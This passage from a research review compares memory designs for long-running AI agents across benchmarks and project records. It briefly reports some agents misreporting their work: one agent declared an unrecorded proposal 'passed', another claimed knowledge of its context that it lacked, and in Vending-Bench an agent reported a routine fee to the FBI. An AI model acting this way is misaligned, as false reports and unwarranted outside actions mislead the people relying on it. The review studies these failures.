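Many of the tests in earlier sections used GPT-4o-mini, so they probably make long contexts and model-written notes look worse than they are now. They may be a better guide to vector search, which hardly improved because a better model can't use a message that the search doesn't return.

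The notebook's result is encouraging for manifests, because the harness loads both the notebook and the manifest in full and the agent can edit single entries in either. But the model was instructed to record names, numbers, plans and changes in the notebook, which is what AgingBench tests. An agent on a real project knows less about what later sessions will need.

### Old versions and changes of model

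Systems that keep every version of a changed detail mostly returned an outdated version. The test is harsh because each of these details has 24 versions across 50 sessions, and few files in the reservoir project would change that often.

Some questions are hard even with the full history in context. In longer runs of 200 sessions, GPT-6 Luna had to give a detail's current value, its previous value and how many values the detail had had so far.

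| Versions of the detail | Current value | Previous value | Number of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 20 | 94% | 78% | 17% |
| 30 | 83% | 64% | 6% |

The model had to answer in one step, whereas an agent could write a script to count the mentions. Still, it's easier to record such things as they happen. In the reservoir manifest, the "replaces" column gives the previous table, and following it back gives the number of versions.

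A project that lasts for months will probably outlast at least one model. In the maintenance test, a new model took over an existing memory while the old model kept answering the questions. When GPT-4o-mini took over GPT-6 Luna's notebook, 18 percentage points more of the stored facts disappeared than if Luna had continued. When Luna took over GPT-4o-mini's notebook, 21 points fewer disappeared than if GPT-4o-mini had continued.

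Upgrading the model can also make an agent lose more of its memory. With the summary plus the latest session, the share of facts lost rose by 64 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 is worse with this design, losing 88% of facts on its own compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5. With the searchable stores, the loss changed by at most 3 points. It therefore seems wise to save a copy of any memory that a model rewrites before switching models, and to compare it with the current version a few sessions later.

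### Finding the stage that failed

These measures describe what went wrong, but not which part of the system to repair. AgingBench finds that out with the method described in the first section, which puts a perfect substitute in place of one part after another. If A₁ is the normal accuracy, A₂ the accuracy with a perfect search of the system's own store, and A₃ the accuracy with the relevant original messages, the errors at each stage are:

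retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

writing error = A₃ − A₂

use error = 1 − A₃

Suppose a system answers 60% of questions correctly, 75% with perfect search and 98% with the original messages. Of the 40% it gets wrong, retrieval accounts for 15 points, writing for 23 and use for 2. The perfect search also returns similar wrong items, such as the cousin's library number, so the agent still has to pick out the right one.

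In one published case, the agent has to name the bank that works with the user's budget app. The user's app is PennyTrack, which works with ZephyrBank. Another person, Alex, uses CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. Six of seven systems incorrectly answered StarlingBank, for different reasons.

| System | Answer | What corrected it | Stage to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search, LightMem, MemoryOS | StarlingBank | Perfect search | Retrieval |
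| Mem0, both kinds of summary | StarlingBank | The original messages | Writing |
| Notebook | ZephyrBank | – | – |

The vector search found the message about ZephyrBank. It also found one saying "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank", but not the messages that showed what "it" was. Mem0 had stored the StarlingBank sentence with the same unexplained "it" and had lost the link between ZephyrBank and PennyTrack, so a better search wouldn't have helped. A project log contains many such sentences. An agent that finds "It's in `data/v3` now" without the message before it can't tell what "it" refers to.

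Given only the relevant messages, GPT-6 Luna made use errors on at most 3% of questions. When the researchers mixed those messages into what each memory system had shown the agent, use errors after 50 sessions rose to 20% with Mem0 and 14% with the summary plus the latest session, but stayed at 2% with vector search. So a poor memory system can also make the agent fail to use correct information it has been given. The researchers treat these figures as a guide to what to repair, not as an exact breakdown of causes.

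### More sessions, same evidence

The histories in AgingBench fill up with deliberately similar facts. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead added sessions that were irrelevant to the question. They kept the sessions containing the answer and added up to 400 others, so the history grew from about 4,200 tokens to 1.03 million. They counted an answer as a success if it was correct and the agent had called its memory no more than twice.

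| Model | HippoRAG, none added | HippoRAG, 400 added | LiCoMemory, none added | LiCoMemory, 400 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 58.2% | 53.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.6% | 63.5% | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.8% | 68.8% | 81.4% | 80.1% |

HippoRAG searches once and returns a fixed number of passages, so the right ones have to outrank more passages as the history grows. LiCoMemory lets the agent follow links through several searches, and with the two larger models its performance hardly declined.

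The two-call limit strongly affects these results. With LiCoMemory, Qwen3-8B exceeded it in 38.6% of runs at the largest size, and allowing five calls raised its success rate from 52.2% to 63.1%. The two larger models with Mem0 exceeded the limit in about 80% of runs. An engineer wouldn't usually mind a third search if it found the right file. HippoRAG's decline is more worrying because it gave wrong answers without reaching the limit.

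Shao and colleagues found smaller declines on LoCoMo, the older test of long conversations. The reservoir project could be harder than either test, because its history is six times as long and most of its sessions are about the same buoys.

### Using what the memory contains

An agent asked a direct question knows what to look for, so AgingBench also turns some of its questions into tasks. For example, "Who is my current nutritionist?" becomes a request to draft an email to "my current nutritionist" about a meal plan. Accuracy fell across the memory systems and settings tested this way. Agents with searchable memories often didn't search for the name, or searched too vaguely. Agents with the whole memory in context sometimes overlooked the name while writing. Most of the failed emails looked finished but had a placeholder, no name or somebody else's name. Only a minority of the wrong replies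 asked the user for the name.

*Mem2ActBench*, the test of filling in a tool's settings from memory, has 400 requests such as "book that flight". Its score, F1, combines the share of settings the agent got right with the share it filled in. Agents scored 10.0 without memory, 30.7 with the best ordinary search and 53.8 when they received the right memories directly. Better retrieval would therefore help most, but agents would still miss nearly half of the possible score.

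Even in the strongest memory systems, the most common error was failing to find the information. But as the systems improved, a larger share of errors came from agents finding the information and not using it. Agents also corrupted long values such as web addresses, which suggests they would corrupt file paths too, and invented values that the user had never given. The agents used Qwen2.5 models, which are now old, so current agents should do better.

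Two other studies suggest, though less clearly, that remembering a fact differs from acting on it. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with a rewritten text memory answered 71% of questions that drew on several sessions. It acted on 64% of 12 facts about the user in tasks like the earlier ones, and on 53% in different tasks. With only three histories and wide variation between them, those gaps could be due to chance. Uddin and colleagues found that memory systems did best at recalling facts, but models without them did about as well at making recommendations.

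### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a benchmark in which agents depend on their own earlier work. It has 701 tasks: 150 in shopping, 270 in group travel, 221 in web search, 40 in mathematics and 20 in physics. Each task has about seven subtasks on average, which the agent completes in separate sessions. For instance, an agent might buy a television in the first session and a soundbar in the second, and then need a wall mount that suits both.

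This table shows how often GPT-5-mini completed the whole task.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| Five memory systems, average | 0% | 0% | 15% | 16% | 33% |
| Four retrieval methods, average | 0% | 0% | 19% | 23% | 48% |

The memory systems, which included Letta and Mem0, helped only in web search, where the histories were longest. Retrieval from the original text did at least as well on average as these systems in every column. Physics has so few tasks that each one changes the score by 5 points.

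The agents did better work than their scores of zero suggest. With the full history, GPT-5-mini made 58% of the shopping purchases correctly. If each of six purchases had an independent 58% chance of being right, the agent would complete 4% of the tasks. Travel tasks are even harder to complete because each traveller's plan has 30 slots to fill. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 also completed no travel tasks, but it met 89% of the individual requirements with the full history in context. It met 42% to 47% with two retrieval methods and 12% to 15% with two memory systems. So using a memory system can cause an agent to miss most of the requirements without changing its task completion score.

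### Why recall scores didn't carry over

According to He and colleagues, memory systems score close to full marks on tests such as LoCoMo but didn't help here for two reasons. The systems return text in a shortened or rearranged form that may not suit the agent, and nobody trained the agent to query them or to use what they return.

The benchmark probably added to the problem by fetching memories only once, at the start of each subtask. In one shopping task, the agent had bought a compact soundbar, and the rules said that compact models needed an articulating wall mount. Keyword search returned the rules but not the purchase. The agent wrote that it didn't know which soundbar it had bought, then chose an unsuitable mount. A second search might have found the purchase. ReFind, the chat-search system described earlier, also did much worse when it could search only once.

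Memory can also preserve a mistake. One web search began with a request for a person whose first degree came from a different university than their later ones. The agent chose Barack Obama. Each later subtask added a condition, such as authorship of a paper connected with geobiology, and the agent tried to make Obama fit. It gave his name as its final answer with 95% confidence. The agent had remembered its first answer correctly but hadn't noticed that it was only a guess.

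Better memory alone wouldn't have solved most of these tasks. When He and colleagues gave agents the correct results of all earlier subtasks, with short descriptions of how to reach them, success rose by 16 points in mathematics but by only 5 in web search, 5 in travel and under 2 in shopping. They interpret this as a failure to use the information. The tasks may also just have been hard for these models, so MemoryArena's low scores don't measure memory alone.

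### Questions about an agent's own work

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests memory of the kind of material a project produces. It contains 2,496 questions about records of agents browsing websites, writing code, querying databases, playing games and doing similar work. Two of the GrepMem tests described earlier came from this benchmark.

Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% of questions correctly with the whole record in context. All 15 existing memory and retrieval systems did worse with the same model. The best two scored 46.1%, Mem0 21.0% and SimpleMem 18.1%. SimpleMem had been among the best in AgingBench, where the facts were sentences about a user, but much of the material here was code, tables and program output. The two tests also used different models, but a good score on conversations clearly doesn't guarantee a good one on work records. The researchers' own system, which links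 each action to the changes it caused and can search by keyword, scored 57.2%.

They also separated writing from retrieval, using simulated tasks in a small grid world.

| System | Relevant steps supplied | Same steps, as the system stored them | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| Mem1 | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

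MemoryBank lost 19 points in writing memories and only 1 in retrieving them, while HippoRAG 2 lost 9 in writing and 16 in retrieving. But Qwen3-32B lost the most in using the information, missing 54% of the questions even when given the exact steps. In AgingBench, GPT-6 Luna missed almost none under similar conditions. The size of this use error depends heavily on the model and on how much reasoning the question needs.

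Zhao and colleagues also found that question scores predicted success at tasks, which seems to contradict MemoryArena. They gave the same agent six kinds of memory in a text adventure and in a set of database problems. Across the six, the correlation between answering questions and completing tasks was 0.96 in the text adventure and 0.98 in the database problems. The results may differ from MemoryArena's because the questions came from the same environments as the tasks and covered causes and current states as well as isolated facts. Six systems is a small sample, and the tests stayed within a single run of work. Still, the results suggest that a developer could learn something from testing an agent's memory with questions about its own project.

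### Noticing that something exists

None of these tests measures whether an agent notices, without a hint, that the project already has what it needs. In AgingBench's tasks, the phrase "my current nutritionist" signals that there is a name to find. The requests in *Mem2ActBench* refer to "that flight", and MemoryArena's shopping instructions mention compatibility with earlier purchases. The request for a seasonal analysis in the reservoir project contains no such hint. The question about lilies is closer to that request, but it depends on a fact about a person, not a file the agent could reuse.

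A test of this could give a new agent a finished project and the request for the seasonal analysis, then use a program to check whether the agent read the existing table or corrected the raw data again. Running the test with each memory design, and once more with the table's path in the context, would separate agents that didn't know about the table from agents that knew and rebuilt it anyway. Some test projects should contain a table that looks suitable but isn't, for example because it lacks the second thermometer's correction, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by reusing every file it finds.

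## What happened in projects that ran for weeks or months?

Agents sometimes fail to notice what a project already has. During an eight-month coding project, agents in three consecutive sessions proposed building a subsystem that already existed. Few records of long projects exist, and most come from people who built the memory system they describe. None has a comparison group, so the records are better evidence of how memory fails than of what prevents those failures.

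### Three proposals for the same subsystem

Helwig's project is a simulation engine in C++ and CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips, with a lot of Python code around it. By August 2026 it had 633,446 lines of code in 1,936 files, plus 448 design files. Helwig had directed the work since January, and Claude Code had done almost all of it in one continuous line of sessions. Nobody counted the early session boundaries, but there were 90 in the last two months, which suggests a few hundred in total.

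Early in the project, the agent proposed adding a subsystem in three consecutive sessions, although the codebase already contained an inactive version of it. The subsystem's design documents were in the context each time, so a larger context window or better search would not have helped.

Helwig treats this as information that was present but unused. The documents may be part of the reason. A design document reads like a plan, so an agent could think the work still needs to be done unless the document says the code exists. A manifest entry marked "built, not in use" would be harder to misread.

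The proposals stopped after Helwig added an inventory that the agent must consult before it proposes anything new, and a warning, labelled DO-NOT-REBUILD, that names the existing subsystem when a request seems to call for a new one. Helwig added both at the same time, while the rest of the project was also changing, and so can't say how much either helped.

### How the project remembers

The memory system, which Helwig has released as SIx Harness, started as a set of files and habits:

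- an index with one line per memory, including a note on where to resume, which the agent reads first after every compaction
- files of fixed rules, which the agent rereads whenever it finishes one strand of work and starts another
- a ledger for each strand, to which the agent adds every decision without rewriting earlier ones

In May, Helwig added a searchable database of documents, transcripts and version history. At the end of each session, the harness also picks out possible decisions and dead ends (approaches tried and abandoned). The agent usually sorts these, and Helwig reviews them in batches. They kept 59 of 154 decisions and 47 of 186 dead ends. Helwig considers the high rejection rate useful because if they kept everything, the list would soon be mostly noise.

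The harness shows a warning only if the user's message passes several filters:

1. The message must look like a request to build, investigate or decide something. If it doesn't, the harness doesn't search at all.
2. The message and the stored record must share enough rare words.
3. The harness must not have repeated the same warning too often in the session.
4. The message must not be automatic, such as a notice that a sub-agent has finished.

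The usual measure of a word's rarity is the weight log(N/n), where N is the number of stored passages and n is the number that contain the word. If the reservoir project had 1,000 passages, "data" might appear in 500 of them and "thermometer" in five. Their weights would be 0.7 and 5.3, so sharing "thermometer" would count for much more. But like a keyword search, a filter based on shared words can miss a record that is worded differently.

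Helwig also ranks sources for when they disagree. Running code and live output come first, then facts the agent worked out in the current session, then documents and stored memories, and last what the model learned in training. The agent should use facts from the current session without deriving them again, but it must check a claim from an old document before acting on it.

Since July, eleven checks have run at the start of each session, including whether the database is up to date and whether the search server responds. The harness then prints one line to confirm that everything works or to describe the fault and how to fix it. Ordinary code, rather than a model, determines whether the model's memory is working.

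### What the record measures

The memory system runs as hooks, small programs that the harness starts at fixed points such as the beginning of a session or the arrival of a message. Between 2 July and 30 August 2026, Helwig recorded 78,933 hook runs, of which 85 (about 0.1%) failed.

| Cause | Failures | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Characters that Windows' default text encoding couldn't handle | 20 | 2 July |
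| A faulty database query and a locked database | 34 | 2–6 July |
| Errors while saving material from a session | 17 | 7–20 July |
| Control characters in saved text | 14 | 8 July–10 August |

All but one of the failures came in the first three weeks. A new memory system needs monitoring because an agent couldn't tell from the conversation that its database had stopped updating. But these figures measure only whether the programs ran, and a program can run without the agent remembering anything.

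The harness's backup model for vector search could never work, because its vectors had 768 numbers and the database needed 1,024. Each attempt to use it wasted time. In the worst case, the harness prepared its warnings 8.1 seconds after a message arrived, past its three-second limit, and the warnings were lost. This apparently happened during a ten-day period with no recorded hook failures.

Helwig examined the warnings from those ten days, 19 to 28 August. The harness received 68 messages, classed 14 as requests to build, investigate or decide, and showed three warnings. Helwig judged all three relevant and reports no false warnings on the other 54 messages. The harness couldn't have shown a warning on those 54, because it searches only when it classes a message as a request. Nobody checked whether the 11 requests that got no warning should have had one.

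Two of the three warnings were also responses to automatic messages, so Helwig added the fourth filter. The other warning reached someone about to make a decision, but nobody knows whether it prevented repeated work. Before the filters, one type of warning had appeared on about four in five requests, often enough that people skipped it. The filters seem to have fixed that, although the sample behind the four-in-five figure no longer exists.

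Helwig acknowledges several limits. This was one project with no control, and newer models arrived while it ran. The people and the agent that built the system also judged it, and the agent helped write the paper. Nobody measured the time spent sorting records or the number of tokens the warnings used.

On 30 August, Helwig preregistered two tests, and neither appears to have a published result. The first turns the warnings off for 14 days but still records when each would have appeared. The human and the agent separately judge whether any session started to rebuild something that a hidden warning had named. Two or more such cases, with fewer in the preceding 14 days, would support the warnings. No cases, with at least five warnings hidden, would count against them. Any other result would be inconclusive.

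At the rate seen in the ten-day period, two weeks would produce only about four warnings, or one or two if those on automatic messages are excluded. The test could therefore provide evidence against the warnings only if the project became busier. That is possible, because activity in those ten days was about a sixth of the usual level. The required inventory would presumably also stay in place, so if nothing was rebuilt, the inventory alone might be the reason.

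The second test turns off the start-up checks for 14 days and measures how much longer it takes to notice and fix faults in the memory system.

### A project that outgrew its own codes

Zhang and Song (2026), in *Written by AI, Managed by AI*, conclude nearly the opposite, that their agents had too much standing structure. They recorded 391 sessions over about a month, in which Zhang directed agents to rebuild a task-sharing platform on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The agents produced about 80,000 lines of code and Zhang wrote none. One agent acted as "chief of staff" and another as developer. The agent read a file called `context.md` at the start of every session and updated it at the end.

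The agents tended to give codes to tasks, modules and decisions, such as TD-01 or D-139. Zhang thought this was efficient and let it continue. Then an agent, relying on memory, wrote that TD-01 was a plugin for reverse challenges, when it was actually a library of shared components. The mistake spread to 13 labels across the project's files, and finding and correcting them took all of session 136.

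In session 215, the chief of staff recited a proposal for handling pending tasks and declared it passed. It sounded complete and consistent. Zhang then searched the files with `grep` and found that the structure the proposal relied on wasn't in `context.md` and that the developer's documents hadn't changed. Zhang and Song call this "phantom legislation". It is the main symptom of "Index Sickness", their term for when an agent reasons about codes and rules without checking them against the files.

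This is the reverse of rediscovery, because the record describes something the project doesn't have. An agent that trusted the record would skip work that still needed doing. The records had also become harder to use because each problem had led to another rule, until the chief of staff's instructions reached 308 lines and Zhang often had to ask what a code meant.

Another file mixed settled decisions with the discussions that led to them. Agents that read it later couldn't tell the two apart and built rejected options into new designs. Zhang and Song therefore separated current state from history. `context.md` now holds only the purpose, method and resources of the current task, and the agent overwrites it when the task is done. A separate log for each session records how decisions came about and which alternatives the project rejected. Agents don't load the logs when they start new work,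 but they can open them to trace an old decision.

An earlier clean-up had cut the number of rules without separating the two kinds of record. The table compares the two attempts.

| | Sessions 136–141 | Sessions 215–252 |
|---|---|---|
| Main change | Fewer rules, merged files | Current state separated from history, plain language instead of codes |
| Rules or instructions | About 1,100 lines to 480 | 308 lines to about 80 |
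| `context.md` | 2,197 lines to 2,256 | 680 lines to 189 |
| Listed decisions | More than 141, unchanged | More than 141 to 5 |
| Index Sickness afterwards | Continued | None observed in about 150 sessions |

### Was the separation responsible?

Zhang and Song acknowledge that the team may have become more careful with practice, but reply that it already had about 140 sessions of experience at the first clean-up, and the failures continued. That is a reasonable argument against practice as the whole explanation. But the second clean-up separated the history, dropped most of the codes and cut the defensive rules by about 75%, all at once, so the record can't show which change mattered. `context.md` had also shrunk from 2,256 lines to 680 between the two clean-ups, and the paper doesn't explain why.

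Zhang's corrections per session fell by 33%, from 45 in 57 recorded sessions to 20 in 38. With so few corrections, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. The fall in confirmed cases of Index Sickness, from nine to none, is more convincing. If nine cases were spread at random across the 95 sessions, all nine would land in the first 57 about 1% of the time. But the cases may not have been independent of one another, and the people who designed the remedy also decided what counted as a case.

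This evidence falls well short of supporting the theory behind the remedy. Zhang and Song argue that a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, can't distinguish valid text from outdated text. They conclude that telling a model to ignore an old plan is "mechanistically ineffective" and that only removing the plan works. But they didn't measure attention or run the same request with and without the old text.

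The controlled tests described earlier contradict the strong version of the claim, because adding a sentence or a date usually made a model disregard outdated text still in its context. The project's failures also have simpler explanations. One agent guessed what a code meant instead of looking it up, and another reported a result without checking the files. Writing "TD-01 (shared component library)" everywhere would probably have prevented the first mistake.

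The remedy also has a drawback that Zhang and Song don't discuss. A file that covers only the current task doesn't list what the rest of the project has produced. In the reservoir project, the table from day 12 would drop out of the file as soon as the agent moved on to something else, and a later agent would find it only if it had a reason to open the right log.

Something similar may have happened in their own project. In session 373, testing revealed that nobody had built one component, an overview bar. The agent traced the gap by reading two planning files, which showed that one design began in session 138 and the other in session 168, so the first had settled its details before the second existed. Zhang and Song present this quick diagnosis as a success for dated records, but the gap had gone unnoticed for about 200 sessions, including more than 100 under the new system.

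### Should a project add reminders or remove rules?

Helwig responds to forgotten work by adding reminders, while Zhang and Song respond to false records by removing material. Both systems start a session from a short file and keep the history in logs that agents only add to. In both projects, unsorted records became a hindrance as they accumulated. Helwig points out, however, that the rules in the 391-session project were present in every session, whereas the filtered warnings are absent from most messages.

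A project could therefore do both, but it is unclear whether the warnings are worth maintaining once the standing files are short. *MUSE* (2026) tests a memory system for scientific coding agents. In one test, a model chose which past experience to show the agent and added advice about it, while the comparison version automatically inserted the most similar experience. Compared with automatic insertion, this raised the share of correct solutions from 66.4% to 79.5% on one benchmark and from 32.1% to 40.5% on another.

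This supports filtering, but both versions inserted something, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent gets no reminders. A separate test on 451 mathematical programming tasks comes closer to showing this. General lessons from earlier work raised the pass rate from 44.8% to 82.7%. Adding examples matched to the problem raised it to 89.4%, and adding filtered reminders during the work raised it to 92.2%. The reminders were added last, when there was little room left for improvement. The lessons were also meant for many separate tasks, whereas Zhang and Song removed codes and patches that had accumulated in a single project.

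A direct comparison could give new agents the same saved copy of a large project under four conditions. Half of the agents would get the long instructions with codes and half would get a short file on the current state, and half of each group would also get filtered warnings. Some requests would call for a component that the project already has, and others would ask whether an unfinished piece of work is done. A program could then count rebuilt components and false reports of completion. If the warnings prevented rebuilding even with the short file, Helwig's approach would have a benefit that removing rules can't provide. The experiment would also have to count the hours spent maintaining each version, because that time could be spent checking the work instead.

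### A subsystem with no record

Vasilopoulos (2026), in *Codified Context*, describes a project that kept far more documentation than either of these. Vasilopoulos, whose background is mainly in chemistry, had Claude Code build a multiplayer simulation of 108,256 lines over 70 days of part-time work and 283 sessions. The written material for the agents came to about 26,200 lines, almost a quarter of the length of the code. It had three parts:

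- a file of about 660 lines with conventions and known problems, which the harness loaded in every session
- instructions for 19 specialist agents, and a table of which one to call for which kind of change
- 34 documents on individual subsystems, which agents fetched through a search tool

Agents used the search tool 1,478 times in 218 sessions. In several controlled tests, agents rarely used such tools, so the difference may come from the standing file, which had instructions on when to search. The document they used most explained which game data to save permanently and which to keep only between levels. It came up in 74 sessions, and Vasilopoulos reports no save bugs in that time, though nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

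The project also came close to a kind of rediscovery that the other two records don't include. An agent about to restructure the game's equipment searched for documentation on the system for dropped items and found none. The system existed in the code, but nobody had documented it. The agent stopped to read about ten source files and write the missing document, and in doing so found old code that the change would have to deal with. It then made the change, which affected 14 files.

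An empty result was useful here because each subsystem was expected to have a document. It still needed interpretation because the tool matched only literal text, and reading the code resolved the ambiguity. An agent that concluded from the empty result that no such system existed might have built a second one.

The most common failure was that documents went out of date. At least twice, an agent followed an outdated document and wrote code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, it calculated damage from data fields that the project had already replaced. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the error. Vasilopoulos later wrote a script that warns at the start of a session if a document may be out of date. It compares recent code changes with a list of the files each document covers. Upkeep took one to two hours a week, or roughly 10 to 20 hours over the project.

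*Co-Writing a Novel With an Agent* describes a similar progression in fiction. Over three months, Craft and Claude produced 626,000 words of manuscript and supporting notes. For about the first week, the agent could read everything each time. When the text outgrew the context window, Craft wrote files on the characters, the style and the current state of the plot. Keeping them up to date took constant work. The agent also became more selective about which files it opened, so Craft often had to remind it to read them. When Craft asked how full its context was, it answered confidently, then admitted that it couldn't see the figures.

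Craft then built an index that the agent can query, for example for what a character knows at a given point in the story. Written procedures now tell the agent which queries to run before it starts a scene, and the index updates whenever someone saves a new version of the text. The system also logs every query and the number of results, so if the agent keeps asking about a character who has no entry, Craft knows to add one. The log can't reveal gaps that the agent never asks about. Craft gives no count of continuity errors before or after the change, so the only evidence of a benefit is Craft's impression.

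### Agents that ran in public

AI Village has run a group of agents every weekday since April 2025 and usually gives them a new goal each week. About every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write down what to remember, adds these notes to the agent's existing memory and starts a new session. When the memory gets too long, the agent has to shorten it.

Agents lose important information this way. AI Village reports that an agent sometimes forgets that it has a Twitter account and never posts again. The agent could ask another model to search the full history for any range of dates, but with no trace of the account in its memory, it has no reason to ask. Another agent or one of its own GitHub projects may happen to remind it.

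Agents there have also failed to act on what they did remember. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes how the organisers asked them to spend 25 May 2026 improving their memory. Claude Opus 4.7 reported that it had sent duplicate feedback to other agents even though its memory contained a rule to check its sent messages first. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then wrote a script that blocks a message until the agent has filled in a short form designed to catch duplicates.

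By the end of the day, a scanner had found more than 118 memory items in ten of the agents' code repositories, listed in a shared format so that agents could find one another's records. This account comes from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes. It covers only that day, so it doesn't show whether the agents kept using what they had built. According to the summary, the agents spent much of their effort that day on memory systems and none on other work.

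Early long-running agents often wrote notes they never read. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which agents manage a vending machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a detailed summary every day and never retrieved one. It still earned the most on average, perhaps because writing the summaries helped it think. Its failures, like those of the other models, mostly began with a false belief about the current situation. Agents assumed goods had arrived as soon as the expected date came, tried to stock the machine too early and mistook the error for a serious problem. In its shortest run, Claude decided the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI. Waiting a few hours and checking the stock again would have solved the problem.

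*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* reports that earlier Claude models playing Pokémon took careful notes but rarely seemed to read them, while Opus 4.5 used its notes well enough to repeat routes it had worked out. This also made it more dependent on them, and one false statement in a note could delay it for days.

*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes a run in which notes both helped and hurt Opus 4.5. It left a necessary item behind, and much later it used its notes to get back to the right place quickly. In another part of the game, it kept writing down wrong conclusions about which switches opened which barriers and needed 112,000 steps to get through. A viewer recalled in a comment on the post that Opus 4.6 once recorded what an important kind of switch looked like, then deleted the note while tidying its memory. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, but it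 also had better vision and new tools in its harness, so memory was only part of the reason.

Viewers could spot these mistakes because they could see the game and remembered what had happened earlier. Gemini Plays Pokémon, a separate run by the independent developer Joel Zhang, gave some of this checking to a second copy of the model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the harness replaced the history with a summary every 100 turns, and that every 25 turns the second copy criticised the player's work and tried to point out hallucinations. The second copy saw the same context as the player, so it could notice a claim that contradicted the current screen. But if a summary had introduced an error and the original evidence was gone, it had no extra information to check the summary against.
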